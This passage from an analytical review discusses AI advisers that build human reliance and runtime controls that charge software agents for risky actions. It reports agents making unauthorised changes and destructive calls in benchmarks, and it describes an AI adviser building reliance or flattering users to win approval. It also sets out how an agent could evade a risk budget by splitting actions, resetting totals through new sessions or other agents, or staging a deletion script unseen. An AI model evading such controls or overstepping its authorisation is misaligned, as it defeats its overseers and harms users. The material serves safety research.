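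Treating reliance as one number, and advice as something people either follow or ignore, is more doubtful. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed each an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations appeared in the final portfolios, but 81% of the employees revised their portfolios. Those who did typically moved about halfway to the recommendation, and many also made changes that the AI hadn't suggested. In Oberman's model, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.37 would instead mean that 37% of people adopted the recommendation exactly and the rest changed nothing. So the average can look like modest reliance when most people have changed their behaviour, although some might have revised their choices on a second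 look without any advice.

People can also use advice to make a different plan. A driver told to turn left may guess that there is traffic ahead and take a third route. Oberman leaves this out, but shows that a person who can respond in this way can guarantee at least as much as one who can't, so his limits on the loss still hold. It is an open question whether that person's guarantee always falls as reliance rises. He answers the objection about a single number by saying that the results should hold for other rules in which growth slows near the top and reliance fades. That seems plausible for the general pattern, but the exact thresholds would change.

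The baseline also stays fixed, as if the person's own skills never changed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that, among 1,222 people working on arithmetic and reading tasks, those who used an AI and then lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who never had it. Oberman accepts that skills fade with disuse and argues that this strengthens his case, since neither a cap nor a reset restores them. He is right that it does, but it also means that $\varepsilon$ can return to zero without the person returning to the baseline.

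In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) discuss a study in which medical trainees repeated an AI's systematic error in later decisions made without it. They were also slightly more accurate on cases where the AI had been right. The AI was no longer giving advice, so its influence in the model would have been zero. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues argue that the right comparison is with how the person would have developed under a different history, because people also change through practice and time.

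The model also assumes that the person's goals never change. If the adviser gradually persuaded someone to prefer B, that person would choose B freely. They could still choose A, so the value they could guarantee, judged by their original goals, would not fall, and the measure would not detect the change. Oberman leaves this to future work.

He also accepts that total variation ignores how serious a change is. He keeps it because it limits the loss under every reward function with values between 0 and 1, and because the earth mover's distance requires a distance between states, which the model doesn't include.

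### Evidence on how reliance grows

In the model, how fast reliance grows depends on the adviser's style, not the quality of its advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students discussed five reasoning questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first experiment, the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. When an adviser that was always right disagreed with them, it persuaded 80% of them in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. For an adviser that was always wrong, the rate fell from 56% to 35%.

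Without feedback, an adviser's past accuracy made no reliable difference to how often it persuaded people. The adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right 38%. The growth rule ignores the quality of advice, which is therefore reasonable where people can't check the advice but wrong where they soon find out whether it was good. The rates include people who found the arguments convincing, so they don't measure $\varepsilon$ directly.

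The high rates in the first conversation also matter because the worked examples start with reliance at zero. If reliance starts at 0.5, the adviser in the path above has no reason to build more, since it would stop building at 0.19. It would also have far more influence from the beginning than it ever has on that path.

Some evidence suggests that a message's style affects reliance. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had about 2,000 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Versions that tried to form a relationship with the user raised reliance by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with versions that avoided it. The topic mattered more, with reliance 8.6 points higher for people who discussed emotional matters than for those who discussed politics. That gap grew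 from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. This is further evidence against using a single number for all topics.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week study of 1,364 people. It compared how inclined people were to ask an AI for advice with how inclined they were to ask close friends or family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller with a flattering AI than with a neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted, which looks more like a single jump than the steady growth in the model.

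People can like an adviser without following its advice, however. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave.

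The assumption about approval may matter most for the reset. In the model, a message that builds reliance loses some approval at first and gains it back later. Kirk and colleagues found nearly the opposite. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that those with more potential to disempower the user received higher approval ratings, though fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. If building reliance raises approval immediately, $c$ is zero or negative, and even an adviser that gives no weight to the future would build reliance, so short sessions would not remove the incentive.

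Data from software development suggest that people hand over more control as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often. Growing trust is one explanation, but experienced users also set more ambitious tasks, and the product improved. In the model, a person who approves everything automatically has an $\varepsilon$ of 1, which makes the adviser an agent that acts directly.

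## Software agents that change files, accounts and databases

A language-model agent with access to a company's systems can delete a file, refund a customer or drop a database table with a single command. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) proposes treating each command as an insurer would. A control system estimates how much risk the command adds, deducts a charge for that risk from the agent's budget, and restricts the agent once the budget runs low.

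Chen first has to decide which actions to charge for. The state has an internal part and an external part, and a contract lists the records that make up the external part, such as ledgers, databases, messages to other people and security permissions. An action bears side effects if, for at least one of these records, the transition distribution differs from the one after a no-op,

$$P(s^{\text{ext}}_{t+1}\mid s_t,a)\neq P(s^{\text{ext}}_{t+1}\mid s_t,\varnothing),$$

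and the agent can't freely undo the change by itself within time and cost limits that the contract sets.

Any total variation above zero counts, so at this stage the distance is only a yes-or-no test. The test covers only the listed records, so the agent's reasoning and electricity use don't count. But it also covers only the next step. Suppose an agent writes a script that will delete customer accounts overnight and saves it in its own workspace. No listed record changes at the next step, so saving the script doesn't count unless the contract also lists the workspace.

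### The charge for extra risk

Comparison with the no-op determines whether an action counts, but Chen measures the action's risk against the safe default, which is the action that serves the same purpose with the least outside commitment. For example, the agent could save a draft instead of sending an email, or log a proposed change instead of dropping a table. The contract fixes these pairs in advance because an operator who could choose the default later would choose whichever made the charge smallest.

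The charge for action $a$ with safe default $a_0$ is

$$c_t(a)=\rho_t(L^{a})-\rho_t(L^{a_0}),$$

where $L^a$ is the eventual loss if the agent takes action $a$ now and then follows a fixed policy, and $L^{a_0}$ is the loss if it starts with the safe default instead. The function $\rho_t$ turns a distribution of losses into a single number. Chen mainly uses the entropic risk measure,

$$\rho(L)=\frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta L}\big],$$

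which gives more weight to rare, large losses as $\theta$ increases.

If an email has a 1% chance of reaching the wrong customer, which would cost $100, and saving a draft costs nothing, the expected loss from sending is $1. The charge for sending is about $18 with $\theta=0.05$ and $1.70 with $\theta=0.01$. A certain loss of $1 has a charge of $1 for either $\theta$. Unlike total variation, the charge can therefore reflect how bad a rare accident would be. But somebody has to choose $\theta$ and assign a dollar value to every loss. If an action lowers the risk, the formula gives a negative number, which Chen counts as zero.

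### Splitting an action, and the running budget

An agent might try to avoid a large charge by splitting a $500 refund into five refunds of $100. To prevent this, Chen bases the charge on a running total within a boundary, such as one company's refunds over one month. If the total so far is $E$, the charge for an action that adds $\Delta E$ is $\Phi(E+\Delta E)-\Phi(E)$, where $\Phi$ is a function that never decreases. When the charges are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving $\Phi$ of the final total minus $\Phi$ of the starting total.

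With $\Phi(E)=E^2/1000$, one $500 refund uses 250 units of budget. Five successive $100 refunds use 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 units, which also add up to 250. If the system treated each refund as the first, the five would use only 50 units in total.

The cancellation is simple arithmetic, but it assumes that within a boundary the risk depends on past actions only through the total, which is harder to justify. Backing up a table and then deleting it is much safer than deleting it and then backing up what is left, although both sequences contain the same two actions. An agent could also reset the total by opening a new session or working through another agent, if these fall outside the boundary. Chen warns that the protection against such resets "fails by default for naive boundary designs".

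The agent starts with a budget $B_0$. Before each action, the system calculates $\bar c_t$, a cautious upper estimate of the charge. If the remaining budget covers the estimate, the action goes ahead and the system deducts the estimate. Otherwise the system blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a person. Total deductions can never exceed $B_0$. If the estimates are all at least as high as the true charges with probability $1-\delta$, then the true charges for executed actions also total at most $B_0$ with at least that probability.

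The guarantee depends on all the estimates being high enough at once, even though the agent may choose its actions in response to earlier prices. This feedback breaks the assumptions of the simplest calibration methods. The guarantee limits the total charge rather than the actual damage, and Chen does not claim that charging makes an agent's behaviour better overall. The agent might refuse to act, or cause more harm elsewhere.

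Chen (2026) replayed 360 recorded runs in which language models proposed changes to a database, in a companion paper titled *Insuring Every Action*. With a budget of 6,250 units, no destructive action went ahead and the average loss was $227. With 6,500 units, 53% of runs included a destructive action and the average loss was $947, compared with about $1,075 without a limit. Dropping a table uses about 6,400 units by itself, so in this test the budget mainly determined whether that one command was allowed. The budget had a more gradual effect in a small refund simulation, where a budget of 400 allowed 63% of the agent's actions, weighted by importance, and the average loss was $52, compared with $302 without a limit.

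This version gives no penalty for reads, small payments or additions to a database. That seems too lenient for additions, since creating an administrator account is also an addition.

### Running the action and the default from the same point

Chen suggests a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, as one way to estimate the loss distributions. The same approach could estimate how an action changes the records themselves:

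1. Save the state of the system just before the action.
2. Run the action from that state, let the agent continue for a fixed number of steps, and repeat this several times.
3. Do the same with the safe default.
4. For each record, compare how often it ends up with each value.

If a customer's record is missing after 3 of 32 runs with the action and none of 32 with the default, the estimated total variation distance for whether the record exists is 3/32, or about 0.09. As in SafeLife, some of this difference may be sampling error.

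A single run of each would not be enough, because a language model's output varies even when nothing else does. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) compared pairs of runs of the same model under conditions that made no measurable difference, and between 22 and 147 of 800 test conversations changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Like Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables, the comparison should also leave out details that differ whatever the agent does, such as exact timestamps. Kovalenko and Redchych leave out a clock reading and the random-number generators when they compare states.

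*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores a complete environment in 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 and 644 milliseconds for two existing systems they measured. It freezes the files at each save and writes later changes to a new layer, so going back only means switching layers. For running programs, it keeps a frozen copy of the process and copies memory only where something changes. This saves so much time because a typical step in their coding tests changed only 12% of the memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

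Dong and colleagues built the system for search and training, where an agent tries many continuations from one point. It can start 64 copies from a single saved state, enough for 32 runs of an action and 32 of its default. That comparison would reveal common effects but would often miss rare ones. If an action deletes a customer's record 1% of the time, there is a 72% chance that the deletion won't occur in any of the action's 32 runs.

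The budget guarantee in *Insuring Every Action* needs much more data. To keep the total chance of failure below 5% over 100 actions, each action's estimate must have at most a 0.05% chance of being too low. Confirming this for one action would take about 6,000 runs without a failure, unless data from similar actions can help. Chen has not yet tested whether the estimates are that reliable.

### What a saved state leaves out

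DeltaBox restores the files and processes inside the sandbox, but an agent may also change a database on someone else's server. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles this by placing a program between the agent and the database. Whenever the agent's command changes rows, the program records which rows it affected and their old values. To restore the database, the program undoes the changes in reverse order. On 50 database tasks, this added 3% to the completion time.

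Unless the database can make separate copies of itself, runs have to happen one at a time, and each must be undone before the next starts. The method also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. Planarian rejects any request it can't undo, so it can't measure the effects of irreversible actions, which are probably the ones people worry about most.

Restoring the sender's computer doesn't remove a sent message from the recipient's inbox, and even deleting it there doesn't make the recipient forget it. Payments are worse because an agent restored to an earlier state may pay again. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that returns to a state saved before a bank transfer and retries it. The model generates a new reference number, so the bank treats the retry as another transfer. Testing a payment 32 times this way could result in 32 payments. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports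 that mechanisms for reversing outside effects are rarer than those for restoring an agent's own memory.

The alternative is to use a simulated bank or mail server, but then the comparison covers only the effects the simulation includes. In the simulated services that Kovalenko and Redchych studied, placing a trading order does not reduce the account balance, and contacting customer support changes nothing.

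### Benchmarks for changes nobody asked for

AppWorld, a benchmark that Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, has 750 tasks in simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and the payment app Venmo. *ProST* (2025) explains that hand-written tests check the state of the database after each task. They also check for unintended changes, so an agent that pays the right friend but deletes an unrelated file should fail.

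A final state doesn't show how the agent got there. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare every change an agent makes with a list of changes the user authorised. Their benchmark, SABench, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the 11 models tested sent the reply but also commented on a related internal ticket. These runs count as successes with an unauthorised change.

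Over 2,211 runs, the models reached the goal 89.2% of the time and made an unauthorised change 15.2% of the time. The rate among successful runs was 12.8%, which is misleading because some requests were deliberately ambiguous, such as a request to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" when there were two. The agent was supposed to ask which one, but the benchmark set no goal for these tasks, so these runs counted as successful whatever it did. On tasks with clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change, which is a better estimate of how often these agents do the job but also change something they shouldn't. Rates for individual models over all tasks ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%, though newer versions have since replaced most of these models.

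A list of authorised changes separates the effects the user wanted from the rest, which impact penalties struggle to do. But somebody has to write the list for each task, and people don't always agree on what belongs on it. When three volunteers judged 106 changes, they reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times.

On 115 of the riskier tasks, Huang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask before it contacted outsiders or changed anything the user hadn't named. The share of runs with unauthorised changes fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, but caution again lowered the success rate, from 95.7% to 79.1%.

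Kovalenko and Redchych rescored an existing test, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. It scores multi-turn tasks by comparing the state of a simulated service with the correct state after each request, so an agent can delete a file, recreate it and still get full marks. Kovalenko and Redchych ran each of the 128 available functions, compared the state before and after, and found that 49 changed something. This is a simple version of Chen's comparison with a no-op, since these services don't change by themselves. Two people and two language models labelled 24 of the 49 as destructive, meaning that the effect reaches other people or can't be undone.

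They then replayed the agents' calls and failed any conversation with destructive calls beyond those in the correct solution, or with certain repeated changes. On the basic tasks, the score of the best open model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, fell from 77.0% to 62.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score fell only from 71.5% to 69.0%, which put it in the lead. The definition of "destructive" is broad enough to include pressing a car's brake pedal, but the open model lost at least 14 points under every annotator's own definition.

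Kovalenko and Redchych also added a scripted user who could answer questions. In the 712 conversations that required a destructive action, no model completed more than six while getting confirmation for every such action. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the user had already asked for those actions and the test instructions didn't require confirmation.

### Single runs and distributions

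These benchmarks judge one run at a time instead of comparing distributions. AppWorld checks the final state, while SABench and CAREFUL-Bench also examine the steps. If an agent deletes the wrong record in 5% of its attempts at a task, a single run misses the problem 95% of the time. Averaging over many tasks gives a reasonable overall error rate, but it doesn't show how the errors are spread across tasks. Repeated runs of each task would distinguish an agent that goes wrong 5% of the time on every task from one that always goes wrong on 5% of tasks and never on the rest, though both get about the same average.

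Like the starting-state baseline, a simple before-and-after check attributes every change to the agent. This hardly matters in a simulated office where only the agent acts, but in a real office the check would count new emails and colleagues' calendar edits against the agent.

A distance between distributions doesn't separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. It would therefore be better to combine the methods by running each task many times and comparing how often each unauthorised change occurs with how often it occurs under the default.

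### When reading removes an option

SABench ignores reads, and CAREFUL-Bench counts them only as wasted effort. Chen gives them a separate privacy budget but no risk charge. Yet reading can have consequences. Zhang (2026) points out in *Seen Is Set in Stone* that a read receipt shows the sender that somebody has seen the message, and that some laboratory tests use up the sample.

Zhang used 60 short stories to test whether language models notice when reading limits what they can do later. In each story, the agent can read some records and then travel back in time once to change something, but whatever it has read stays true. In one story, a dance troupe probably forgot to load its dragon head onto a van. The agent can go back and load it, unless it has looked at a photo showing the head left behind. Looking at the photo first reduces the best possible chance of success from 100% to 30%.

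The table covers the 30 stories that contain a record the agent should leave unread. For each record, the fourth column lists what could no longer be changed if the agent read it.

| Model | Read it when harmless | Read it when harmful | Read it when harmful, with notes | Success when harmful, without notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 0% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 4% | 82% |
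| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 12% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 0% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 81% | 45% |

The best possible strategy succeeded 91% of the time when reading was harmful. Sonnet read the harmful record more often than the harmless one, although it seemed to understand the rule. When it later tried a change that its reading had blocked, it almost always predicted the change would fail.

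Comparing the records with a no-op would miss this kind of effect. Looking at the photo moves nothing, so the distribution over the dragon head's location stays the same. Only the result of a later action changes. A penalty on lost options could detect this, and so could total variation if the state included a list of the facts the agent can no longer change.

The time-travel rule is artificial, so these rates don't show how often agents make such mistakes in real software. For Haiku, Luna and Sonnet, a general reminder under every record worked about as well as the detailed notes, even though it didn't identify the facts at stake. Zhang suggests that reminders in the descriptions of an agent's tools might help in practice, but has not tested this. Kovalenko and Redchych added labels such as "destructive" to their function descriptions and found no measurable change in any of the eight models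 they tried.
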